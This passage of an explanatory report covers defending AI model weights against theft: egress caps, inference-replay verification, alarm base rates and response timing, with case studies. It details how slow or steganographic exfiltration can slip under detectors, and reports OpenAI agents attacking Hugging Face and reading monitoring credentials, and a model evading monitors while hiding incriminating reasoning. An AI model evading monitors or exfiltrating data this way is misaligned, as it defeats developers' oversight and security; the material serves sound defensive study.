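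An intruder can also spread the theft over months and use only a small part of the link's capacity. Rinberg distinguishes theft too fast for people to stop, theft over days or weeks, and theft so slow that the model is out of date before it finishes. He expects egress limits to rule out the fast kind and wants monitoring to deal with the rest.

A cap can make theft too slow to be useful, even without monitoring, but it has to be very low. If a model's lead over freely available ones lasts six months, the cap must be below about 500 kilobits a second for a 1-terabyte theft to take longer than that. If the intruder can compress the data tenfold, the limit falls to 50 kilobits a second. Even at 2 bits per token, a link that slow carries only about 2 billion tokens of answers a day, 2% of the traffic in the earlier example. That may be enough for internal research, but a large public service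 would need a higher cap, so it would also have to detect theft.

The developer can make slow theft harder by rearranging the weights from time to time. The order of many of a model's internal parts is arbitrary, so a program can shuffle them without changing the model's answers. Pieces copied before a shuffle don't fit with pieces copied after it. Greenblatt notes that an intruder could try to undo each shuffle, but doing so unnoticed might be hard. Inference verification, which re-runs a sample of answers to check for tampering, makes it riskier to hide stolen data in the traffic.

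### Small secrets and use from inside

Even the tightest practical cap lets small secrets through. A 256-bit encryption key crosses a 1-megabit-per-second link in a fraction of a millisecond, and an intruder who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only that key to decrypt them. The cap therefore protects the weights only if the keys stay inside hardware that never releases them.

Fine-tuning can also produce secret weights that are small. A LoRA adapter for a publicly available model may be the only private part of the system, and it is often only 10 to 200 megabytes. Sending a 100-megabyte adapter over a 1-megabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes. Rinberg estimated from his colleagues' use that a team of about 20 AI safety researchers sends out about 0.7 gigabytes a day, so a cap that allowed their normal work would also allow an adapter of that size to be sent out within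 hours.

Smaller complete models pose a similar problem, because companies often build them to answer many questions cheaply. If the answers total 200 gigabytes a day, a 100-gigabyte model could leave in half a day.

An intruder who cannot remove the weights may still run the model where it is. Greenblatt thought this considerably less harmful than theft but still a serious problem. Unlike theft, this use ends when the developer shuts the intruder out. The cap also does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so Greenblatt's version has a single entrance and guards who search everyone leaving.

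### Training across several sites

Developers that train one model in several data centers need fast links between them. Each site calculates changes to the weights from its own share of the data, and the sites then combine their results. If they exchange 1 terabyte every hour, the link has to carry 2.2 gigabits a second. An intruder who could divert that link to a destination they controlled would have the whole model in an hour.

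Thiergart and colleagues require each weight enclave to fit in a single facility and rule out direct network links between enclaves. Transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible, or at least very different from current practice. Their speculative example is a form of reinforcement learning in which couriers carry the updates between sites once a day.

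A courier can move a terabyte in a few hours, much faster than a 1-megabit link, but the sites would have to train separately for a day between exchanges, so their versions of the model would diverge. Encrypted drives also bring back the problem of protecting small secrets, because a thief who stole a drive would need only its key to read it. The developer could avoid these problems by training at one site, if it could find one with enough power and space for the chips.

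The draft treats this restriction as an open question. Other parts of the SL5 network may connect over long distances through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. If further study showed that such links could withstand attacks by the most capable states, the restriction might be relaxed to allow faster connections between enclaves. The draft calls for evidence on this and for new ways to train without fast links.

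### Copying a model from its answers

An egress limit cannot stop distillation, in which a customer collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The customer doesn't need the weights, and the answers leave through the permitted channel. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts and clearly improves the imitator in fields such as programming, cyberattacks or biology. At 1,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts total 20 megabytes and would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in under three minutes. Long transcripts of agents at work might be 50 times that size and would still take only about two hours.

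An imitation trained on a model's answers is usually a lesser loss than the weights. Brown and colleagues note that such imitations typically perform significantly worse than the original. The defenses also differ, because the developer has to make the answers themselves less useful for training. Anthropic summarizes Fable 5's reasoning and has a smaller model shorten much of the text Fable 5 writes between tool uses. In the company's tests, these measures clearly reduced what an imitator gained in programming and cyber operations, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the measures as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

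Both measures also reduce the amount of text that has to leave, so a developer that adopts them could lower its egress limit a little. But they may also make the weights more attractive to steal. Anthropic expects attackers to turn to theft as it becomes harder to get what they want by posing as customers.

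## Monitoring for theft

An egress limit gives a developer time to stop a theft, but only if somebody notices it while it is happening. Monitoring software records activity around the weights and flags suspicious events for people who can respond. Theft is hard to detect because ordinary work produces a huge number of events, and a theft can resemble many of them.

### What each signal can show

An access log records which account opened a file, when, and from which machine. After a suspected theft, investigators can use it to see which copies an intruder reached. It can also trigger an alarm when an event breaks a simple rule. For example, if only three programs need to read the weights, any other program that reads them is suspicious, no matter who runs it. The log is less useful when many people have good reasons to open the file, because theft and legitimate use then produce the same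 entries.

Traffic monitoring shows how much data each machine sends and where. If a server normally sends 15 to 25 gigabytes a day, a terabyte in one day is at least 40 times the usual amount and easy to detect. A theft is harder to detect if the data is sent more slowly. A spike may also be innocent, such as one caused by a new backup or a move to another data center.

Decoy files give a much clearer signal because they have no legitimate use. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy that alerts its owner when somebody loads it. Pickle, a common format for saving models, allows a file to run code on loading. Attackers often abuse this feature, but NVIDIA's security team used it to make the decoy look up a unique internet address, which triggers the alert. NVIDIA says such decoys need almost no maintenance and cause few false alarms if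 well placed, though it gives no figures. It still prefers safer file formats. With those, the storage system can raise the alarm when somebody opens the decoy, before anyone loads it. Decoys do not detect an employee who knows where the real weights are and goes straight to them.

Staff behavior is the weakest of these signals on its own. An engineer who starts opening models unrelated to her project may have a new assignment, and one who downloads large files shortly before resigning may be handing over her work. This behavior is still worth monitoring among the few people who can reach the weights, because access controls do the least to stop them. Monitoring everyone as closely would intrude on many people's privacy and produce far more false leads.

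Finally, the developer can examine its model's answers, in case an intruder who controls the serving machine is using them to send out stolen data. Simple filters flag long strings of numbers, or text to which another model assigns a low probability. They are easy to run but catch only crude attempts. A stronger check compares each answer with what the model should have written.

### One theft among a million transfers

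Suppose a company makes 1 million data transfers a day, and its alarm wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

1,000,000 × 0.1% = 1,000 false alarms a day

An alarm that checks a million transfers a day and judges 99.9% of them correctly raises about 365,000 false alarms a year. If one theft happens each year and the alarm always catches it, the chance that any particular alarm is real is about 1 in 365,000. This base-rate problem affects any search for a rare event.

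If each alarm takes an investigator 15 minutes, the workload depends on the false-alarm rate as follows:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Investigators on duty each day (8-hour shifts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 313 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3 |
| 0.001% | 10 | Less than one |

Few companies would keep 31 people on this task every day of the year. A smaller team would have to ignore most alarms or give each one a minute or two. After months of false alarms, its members would also expect the next one to be false and accept the first plausible explanation. That makes them more likely to dismiss correct warnings, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some warnings about training environments.

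The developer could raise the threshold so that the alarm sounds only for more extreme events. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.001%, a manageable ten alarms a day, but also means that the alarm catches only half of all thefts. A missed theft of weights is permanent, so the developer has reason to keep the threshold lower than a bank would and pay for more investigators.

The developer can also reduce the number of events. If the weights sit in an enclave that makes only 100 transfers a day, the original alarm gives one false alarm every ten days. Preventive controls have removed most of the harmless activity that used to set it off, even though the alarm itself is unchanged.

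Another option is to require two signals before calling an investigator. If each has a 0.1% false-alarm rate and they are unrelated, both will go off for about one in a million harmless transfers, or about one a day at a million transfers a day. In practice the signals are often related, since moving a model to a new data center can trigger both an access alarm and a traffic alarm. Requiring both also misses more thefts. If each signal independently catches 90% of thefts, both will go off for only 81%.

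Grouping alarms by account often works better. For example, if the million transfers come from 10,000 accounts, each account might set off a false alarm about once in ten days. If a thief then moves the weights through one account in 1,000 pieces, and the alarm detects only 1% of them, that account still sets off about ten alarms, which would rarely happen by chance. The cause might be a faulty backup program rather than theft, but the investigator has only one account to examine.

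### Replaying a model's answers

Inference verification applies this approach to the answers a model serves. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, assume that an intruder fully controls the machine running the model. Their defense works in four steps:

1. A separate server records each question and answer, the version of the model and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices.
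2. A verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the same questions through a trusted copy of the model with the same seeds.
4. If the recorded answers differ from the expected ones by more than usual, the security team investigates.

The verification server needs the seed because a model normally chooses among several plausible tokens. Suppose the model gives "dose" a probability of 60%, "amount" 30% and "level" 10%. The program assigns "dose" the numbers from 0 to 0.6, "amount" those from 0.6 to 0.9, and "level" those from 0.9 to 1. It then uses the seed to draw a number in that range. If the draw is 0.72, the answer should contain "amount", and the server can confirm this because it gets the same draw from the same seed. Without the seed, the server could determine only that all three words were plausible.

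The two machines' results don't always match, even when nobody has interfered. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Rounded to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order often depends on how many customers' requests the machine is handling at once.

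Such differences are usually tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the draw falls close to a boundary. If the draw was 0.6001, a machine that calculates 60.02% for "dose" will pick "dose" instead of "amount". With a draw of 0.72, the calculation would have to be wrong by 12 percentage points to cause the same mismatch. The verification server can therefore rate a mismatch as more suspicious the larger the error needed to explain it.

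Rinberg and colleagues measured this noise by sending OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the replies, every reply that had reached that point continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8% for a small Llama model on their own equipment, which suggests that most of the variation came from how a busy commercial service runs.

They then calculated the maximum amount of hidden data that could pass the check. An intruder can convey nothing at a point where the verification server would accept only one token, and at most one bit where it would accept two. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit that holds for any method of hiding data in the choice of tokens, including methods nobody has thought of. In tests on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, the check worked best on Qwen3-30B, where it cut the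 data that answers could carry to less than 0.5% of the original amount. That would slow a theft at least 200-fold. For a 1-terabyte model and a similar amount of daily traffic, the minimum time to steal the weights would rise from about one day to more than 200.

A busier service would have less protection. At 4 terabytes of answers a day, stealing the weights would take 6 hours without the protection and 50 days with it, or 5 days with it if the thief can compress the weights tenfold. However, Rinberg and colleagues expect real thefts to fall well short of their upper limit.

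Their false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper gives it as below 1% of tokens in the summary but as 0.01% in the list of contributions. If a service produces 100 billion tokens a day and checks 1% of them, the first rate would allow up to 10 million false flags a day and the second would produce 100,000. Both are far too many for people to examine one by one, so the developer has to combine the results by customer, by machine or over time. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of grouping to whoever runs the system, because the best one depends on how the intruder spreads the stolen data.

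Checking takes fairly little computing. The verification server can process a question and its answer together and work out the expected token at every position in one pass, typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the answer. If it is 5 times as fast, checking 1% of answers adds about 0.2% to the developer's computing. The sample can also be small, and its size doesn't need to grow with total traffic. If an intruder has altered 1% of answers, checking about 460 gives a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer, and checking 12,460 gives the same chance of including at least 100.

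The check is normally detective, because it runs after the customer has received the answer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a developer could hold each answer until it passes and have the model generate it again if it fails. That would make the check preventive, but the developer would have to check every answer, which would delay it. Replay also finds ordinary software faults, so a developer may want it for reliability alone.

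### Adding up evidence over many answers

One mismatch is weak evidence, so the verification server needs a rule for combining results. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper on replay, recommends batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, which are large enough to detect a wrongly configured model reliably. The result applies to the whole batch, so it does not identify the answer that caused it.

If a developer keeps checking batches for years, even a rare false alarm becomes likely. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), published in October, gives a rule that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

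The rule keeps a score that starts at 1. Suppose that at most 10% of harmless answers contain a mismatch of a certain size. At the rule's most sensitive setting, each answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and each answer without one halves it. For harmless traffic, the average multiplier is then at most:

10% × 5.5 + 90% × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow while the server behaves normally, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is provably at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If an intruder makes such mismatches more common, the score can rise very quickly. The actual monitor averages seven scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and sounds the alarm when the average reaches 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they underestimated the normal rate of mismatches, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

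They tested the rule on four open models. For each, they used 250 harmless answers to set up the monitor and another 250 to test it. They then drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers at random from the test set, and did the same for answers altered by two kinds of attack. The intruder did not know the seed in the simpler attack, but in the harder one he knew it and leaked data at three slower rates. The table gives the share of streams that set off the alarm.

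| Model | Simpler attack | About 0.01 bits per token | About 0.02 bits per token | 0.03–0.05 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The alarm detected the simpler attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and never went off for harmless streams. It did much worse against the slower attacks on the last two models, which had more mismatches in their harmless answers. An alarm that reacted to any mismatch would have been useless, because between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one across the four models.

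Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also used Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 classification of tokens as an instant alarm, which sounded at the first token classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in at least 98% of harmless streams and missed the simpler attack every time. Rinberg and colleagues never proposed this use, so the result doesn't refute their method, but it does show that a reasonable score for single tokens can perform very badly as an alarm.

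The limit of 250 answers makes the slow attacks look somewhat safer for the intruder than they are. A service that writes 100 billion tokens a day in 500-token answers produces 200 million answers a day and could check 250 in moments. But more checking helps only if the attack pushes mismatches above the rate the monitor accepts as normal. That rate was high partly because only 125 answers went into estimating it. Even if a kind of mismatch appeared in none of them, the rule's safety margin allowed for it in up to 5.6% of harmless answers. With 12,500 answers, the margin would shrink to about 0.06%, so a larger setup might catch some of the attacks that the test missed.

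An undetected intruder stealing 0.03 bits per token would need about seven years to take a terabyte, even using every answer from that service. Tenfold compression would cut this to nearly nine months, or to less than four weeks if the service were also ten times as busy. This kind of monitoring cannot protect small secrets, because an intruder could steal a 256-bit key in only about 17 answers.

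The 1% bound covers a single monitor, so a developer running 1,000 separate ones might see up to ten false alarms. It also holds only if the mix of questions, the model and the equipment stay the same as during setup, and the developer must be sure that the server was not compromised at that time. A commercial service changes often, so it would need frequent recalibration. All four test models were small compared with frontier models. The 1,000 streams for each setting reuse the same 250 answers, so they are not independent trials.

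A verifier may instead be able to remove most of the harmless mismatches. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that replay on NVIDIA chips matched the original to the last bit if the verifier used the same type of chip, the same software and settings, and the same number of simultaneous requests. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds almost no overhead. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several chip types exactly on an ordinary processor. If this works in large commercial systems, any mismatch would be a reason to investigate, and the slow attacks in the October test could no longer hide among harmless mismatches.

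### How OpenAI monitors its models

OpenAI monitors what its AI models do, such as the commands they run. This monitoring does not cover staff or stored files, but it is relevant to theft because a model with access to tools could steal data or help someone else steal it. OpenAI described an expanded version in August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorized access, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. This staging is a sensible answer to the base-rate problem. If the detectors flagged 1,000 of a million actions and the investigators dismissed 99%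 of those, people would have to review 10.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Before this policy, on-call staff let the test behind the July attack continue after the alert in June.

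The first 30 minutes are counted from when the monitoring system flags the activity, so they exclude any time before that. The August announcement gave targets but did not report how often the teams met them or what the false-alarm rate was. A high false-alarm rate would make the default disruptive, because every alarm the teams could not resolve in time would stop somebody's work.

OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitors, with large differences between workloads. At 20%, a job that needs $10 million of computing to run the model would need about $2 million more for monitoring. The 20% overhead is about 100 times the 0.2% in the replay example, mainly because OpenAI inspects every token and follows up with further models, while replay can check a small sample.

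Before the July attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier models in internal use and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor all training and inference that used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it added all other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release in September, extended the requirement to customers' use of Astra with tools.

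The same document gives a reason not to rely too heavily on this monitoring. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI notes that these tests were mostly artificial and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol in its other evaluations. Besides adding monitoring, OpenAI strengthened its protection and encryption of the weights, and these controls do not depend on reading the model's reasoning.

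### Authorized users, altered logs and partners' copies

Monitoring is weakest when the thief's actions are part of his job. If an engineer has permission to copy weights to a new data center, the logs of a genuine transfer and of a theft may look the same until the copy goes somewhere it shouldn't. Replay has a similar weakness because it compares answers with those of the approved model and software, and so does not flag anything the approved system would produce. An employee who can change the approved version could change what counts as normal, so the developer needs a second person to review such changes.

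All these methods also depend on accurate records. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read credentials for its security monitoring tool, which shows that an intruder may reach the monitoring system too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a fingerprint of each record on several independent systems, so that anyone who later altered a record would have to break into all of them to hide the change, though this does not help if the record was false from the start.

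A record made outside the servers is harder to falsify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data center to compute fingerprints of all the traffic. An auditor could later pick fingerprints at random and ask for the matching data. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. The system is meant for international agreements on AI, where neither side trusts the other, but a developer could also use it against an intruder in its own servers. It is still a design, and it would miss data that leaves by another route, such as on a drive carried out of the building.

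The verification server creates a risk of its own because it needs a copy of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues would restrict its output to little more than whether each answer passed. That takes very little bandwidth, so the developer can set a far lower egress limit on this server than on the ones that serve customers.

Copies held by partners are the hardest to monitor. When another company runs the model, its systems record who opened the files and what data was sent out, and the developer sees only the records that company shares. A contract can require the partner to share its logs promptly, but the administrators who keep those logs may themselves be suspects. The developer could regenerate a sample of the partner's answers on its own machines and compare them, but this would detect only theft through the answers. If a customer runs the model on its own premises and shares no logs,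 the developer may learn of a theft only when the model turns up somewhere else.

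## Whether the alarm comes in time

A developer that notices a theft while the data is still leaving can stop it, so the alarm prevents the loss instead of merely revealing it. For that to happen, detection and response together have to take less time than the copying:

detection time + response time < time to exit

A terabyte of weights takes about 9 days to copy over a 10-megabit-per-second link. Suppose the security team needs a day to cut the connection. If an alarm sounds on day 3, the thief gets less than half the file, but if it sounds six hours before the copying ends, the thief gets all of it before the team can cut the connection.

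### Time-based security

The condition comes from time-based security. *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) writes it as P > D + R, where P is protection time (how long a barrier holds), D is detection time and R is reaction time. In Schwartau's example, a robber with a hammer gets through a jewelry store's window at once, so P is zero. The alarm takes a second to detect him and the police take two minutes to arrive, so the owner has to ask how much he can steal in 121 seconds.

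Schwartau thought nobody could measure P, the protection time, for a computer network, because administrators misconfigure their defenses and new flaws appear every day. He advised companies to assume that P was zero and concentrate on faster detection and reaction. This makes sense when the damage grows with each minute of the intrusion, but with weights, most of the damage comes when the copy is complete. An egress limit also makes P measurable, since P is the size of the file divided by the cap.

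Response time is easy to underestimate. Schwartau divides it into notifying somebody, getting that person to where they can act, and fixing the problem. His example allows two, five and two minutes for these steps, but he says notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. Copying a terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second link takes 22 hours, so a thief who started on Friday evening would finish on Saturday.

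An aircraft hijacking shows how a slow response can waste immediate detection. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who took over his own flight in February 2014 and told ground control. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, and the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02. To prevent this kind of failure, Schwartau recommends agreeing in advance which alarm justifies which action. For weights, that would mean letting the person on duty at night cut off a data center's outgoing traffic without first getting an executive's approval.

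### The rule at nuclear sites

Designers of nuclear security systems use the same condition. A handbook from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains that barriers cannot hold forever and are meant to give guards time to arrive. Delay before the first detection does not help the guards, because they do not yet know anyone is there. A training slide from Sandia (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, puts this as "There is no delay without detection". If a wall takes an hour to cut through and the only sensor is behind it, the wall gives the guards no extra time.

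The critical detection point is the IAEA's term for the last point at which an alarm still leaves time to stop a theft. If a thief is copying out a terabyte over a 10-megabit-per-second link and the response takes one day, that point comes a little over eight days into the transfer. A later alarm may help investigators, but it comes too late to protect the weights.

Sandia counts an alarm at a nuclear site as a detection only after somebody has assessed it and decided that it is genuine. By this standard, the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff let pass in June 2026 was not a detection. A developer that treats the first automatic flag as the time of detection leaves out the period in which people assess the flag and may misjudge it.

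The comparison with nuclear material has limits. A stock check can later reveal that plutonium was stolen, but not that weights were copied, because the originals are still in place. However, weights become obsolete, unlike plutonium, so a tight egress limit offers some protection even without detection. It can slow the copying until the model has lost most of its value.

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* warns that an insider may remove nuclear material over a long period, in amounts too small for the measuring system to detect. An engineer could steal model weights the same way, by copying them slowly enough to stay within the normal variation of daily traffic.

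### The cap that follows

For an egress limit, the timing condition gives the highest safe cap on outgoing data:

cap < size ÷ (detection time + response time)

For a model of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a total of one hour gives 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 3,600, or about 2.2 billion bits a second. Longer totals require much lower caps:

| Detection plus response | Highest cap | Highest cap if the thief compresses the weights tenfold |
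|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.2 gigabits a second | 220 megabits a second |
| 1 day | 93 megabits a second | 9.3 megabits a second |
| 1 week | 13 megabits a second | 1.3 megabits a second |
| 30 days | 3.1 megabits a second | 310 kilobits a second |
| 90 days | 1 megabit a second | 100 kilobits a second |

These caps leave no margin, because the response would finish at the same moment as the copy. A thief who had most of the file might also be able to make up for the missing part with further training, though nobody has published a test of this on a frontier model. A developer would have to halve each cap to stop every theft at the halfway point.

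The formula also gives the longest that detection and response can take under a given cap on outgoing data. A service that has to send out 200 gigabytes of answers a day could lose a 1-terabyte model in 5 days, so detection and response have to take less than 5 days in total. At 4 terabytes a day, they have to take less than 6 hours. OpenAI's targets of 30 minutes for an alert and 30 minutes for a decision would fit within either limit if the system flagged the theft promptly. Fast detection is therefore most valuable to a developer with a busy public service, because it cannot lower its cap very far.

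The transfer time starts when the weights begin to leave, which may be long after the intruder gets in. He first has to enter the company's network, take over an account and reach the machines that hold the model. If an alarm goes off at any of these steps, defenders have the whole transfer time to respond.

### Why delay and detection multiply each other

Real alarms do not sound after a fixed time. Each check has some chance of noticing the thief, and a slower transfer allows more checks. The IAEA calculates the chance of detecting an intruder in time as:

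1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₖ)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the chances of detection at each check that comes early enough for the response to succeed. Later checks do not count. Suppose a developer inspects its outgoing traffic once a day and needs one more day to stop a theft. The chance of detecting a 1-terabyte theft in time is then:

| Cap | Checks that come in time | Each check has a 0% chance | Each has a 2% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
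|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 megabits a second | 8 | 0% | 15% | 57% |
| 1 megabit a second | 91 | 0% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

Detection fails if the link is so fast that the weights are gone before the first check, or if the detector can't detect the theft at any speed. Between these extremes, slowing the link makes a better detector more valuable, and vice versa. When the overall chance of detecting the theft in time is small, it is roughly the number of checks made before the weights are gone multiplied by the chance of detection at each check, so 8 checks at 2% give about 16%, close to the exact figure of 15%. Doubling the number of checks or the chance at each would nearly double the overall chance.

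The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, which is optimistic when the same software does all of them. A thief who disguises his traffic well enough to pass on Monday will probably pass on Tuesday too. If 40% of thieves had a disguise that the software could never recognize, even 91 checks would detect no more than 60% of thefts. Adding a different kind of check, such as replaying a sample of the model's answers, would help more than repeating the same one.

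The response also has to work. OpenAI's first repair of its package service in July 2026, for example, failed. The IAEA accounts for this by multiplying the chance of interrupting an intruder by the chance of defeating him once the guards arrive. If a security team had an 80% chance of closing the thief's route after a timely alarm, the 57% in the table would fall to 46%.

If nobody ever detects a theft, the detection time in the timing formula is infinite and the highest safe cap is zero. No working service can meet that limit, and any cap above zero only determines how old the model is when the thief finishes.

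### Linwei Ding at Google

In the best-documented theft from an AI company by one of its own staff, a Google software engineer copied files for about a year, and Google discovered it months after he stopped. The engineer, Linwei Ding, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, which described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine, and Google's networking hardware, but did not include model weights.

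While still employed at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports the prosecutors' claim that an intern used Ding's identification card at the office while Ding was in China promoting the company. The entry records would have shown him at work as usual.

According to the 2024 indictment, Google noticed Ding uploading more files in early December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. It then suspended his access, searched its records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before and ended nearly 8 months before. Prosecutors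 also said that Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer that December.

Slowing the uploads could not have made up for such slow detection. Prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of material at trial. Even if those pages filled a gigabyte, they would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in a little over two hours. Google's better chance was to keep the files from going to a personal account, or to notice an early upload and stop the rest.

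A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, federal judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions but left the trade-secret convictions in place, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the secrets, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the restitution at nearly $190,000.

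Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. It is unclear how much harm the theft did. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*.

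Ding does not seem to have been an especially capable thief. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A trained agent with the same access would probably have been harder to detect. But a terabyte of weights would have been much harder to hide than a few thousand pages, so the 19 months are better evidence about insiders taking documents than about the theft of weights.

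### The Microsoft signing key

In 2023 a customer discovered a theft that Microsoft had missed. Intruders linked to China had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which show that a user has already logged in. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems meant that tokens signed with it also opened business and government mailboxes. From about mid-May, the intruders used forged tokens to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations.

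The US State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, about a month later. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using detailed logs that the department paid extra for. The department told Microsoft the next day, and Microsoft had blocked the key by early July. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the case, reported in 2024 that the intruders had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

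The intruders used the key for a month before discovery, but Microsoft has never established how or when they stole it. It first suggested that the key had been in a record of a 2021 system crash, but later said it had found no such record containing the key. The theft could therefore have gone undetected for as little as a month or for more than two years.

An egress limit would not have delayed the theft, because a signing key is tiny. Revoking the key made it useless but did not recover the emails. The State Department could discover the theft only because the intruders had to use the key on Microsoft's systems, where their activity left records. Someone who runs stolen weights on their own machines leaves no such records for the developer or its customers to find.

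### The contractors at Anthropic's suppliers

In one case at Anthropic, detection was slow but the response was very fast. Anthropic pays outside suppliers whose workers rate and label data for training its models. Several of these workers exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to run Anthropic's models for purposes outside their assigned work.

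The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic learned of this route from an outside tip in April 2026, after it had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the route gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not take weights, reach customer data or get into the company's core networks.

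If "several weeks" means four, detection took 672 hours and containment took 1.5, or about 0.2% of the total. Even an instant response would have shortened the contractors' access by only 1.5 hours, so earlier discovery would have helped far more.

Late discovery was still useful in this case because the contractors could use the models only on Anthropic's machines. If a similar flaw had exposed a terabyte of weights for four weeks, Anthropic would have needed to cap outgoing data at about 3.3 megabits a second, or about 36 gigabytes a day, to prevent a complete copy from leaving before the tip arrived.

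### How long intruders usually stay

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers targeted attacks that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and so start with an employee's access. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a network, averaged 393 days.

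If a thief spent the whole of each period copying a 1-terabyte model, the cap would have to stay below these levels:

| Time before discovery | Days | Highest cap |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's median for all cases | 14 | 6.6 megabits a second |
| Microsoft key, from first known use | 31 | 3 megabits a second |
| Mandiant's median for espionage | 122 | 760 kilobits a second |
| Mandiant's average for BRICKSTORM | 393 | 240 kilobits a second |
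| Ding's uploads, from the first to Google's search | 587 | 160 kilobits a second |

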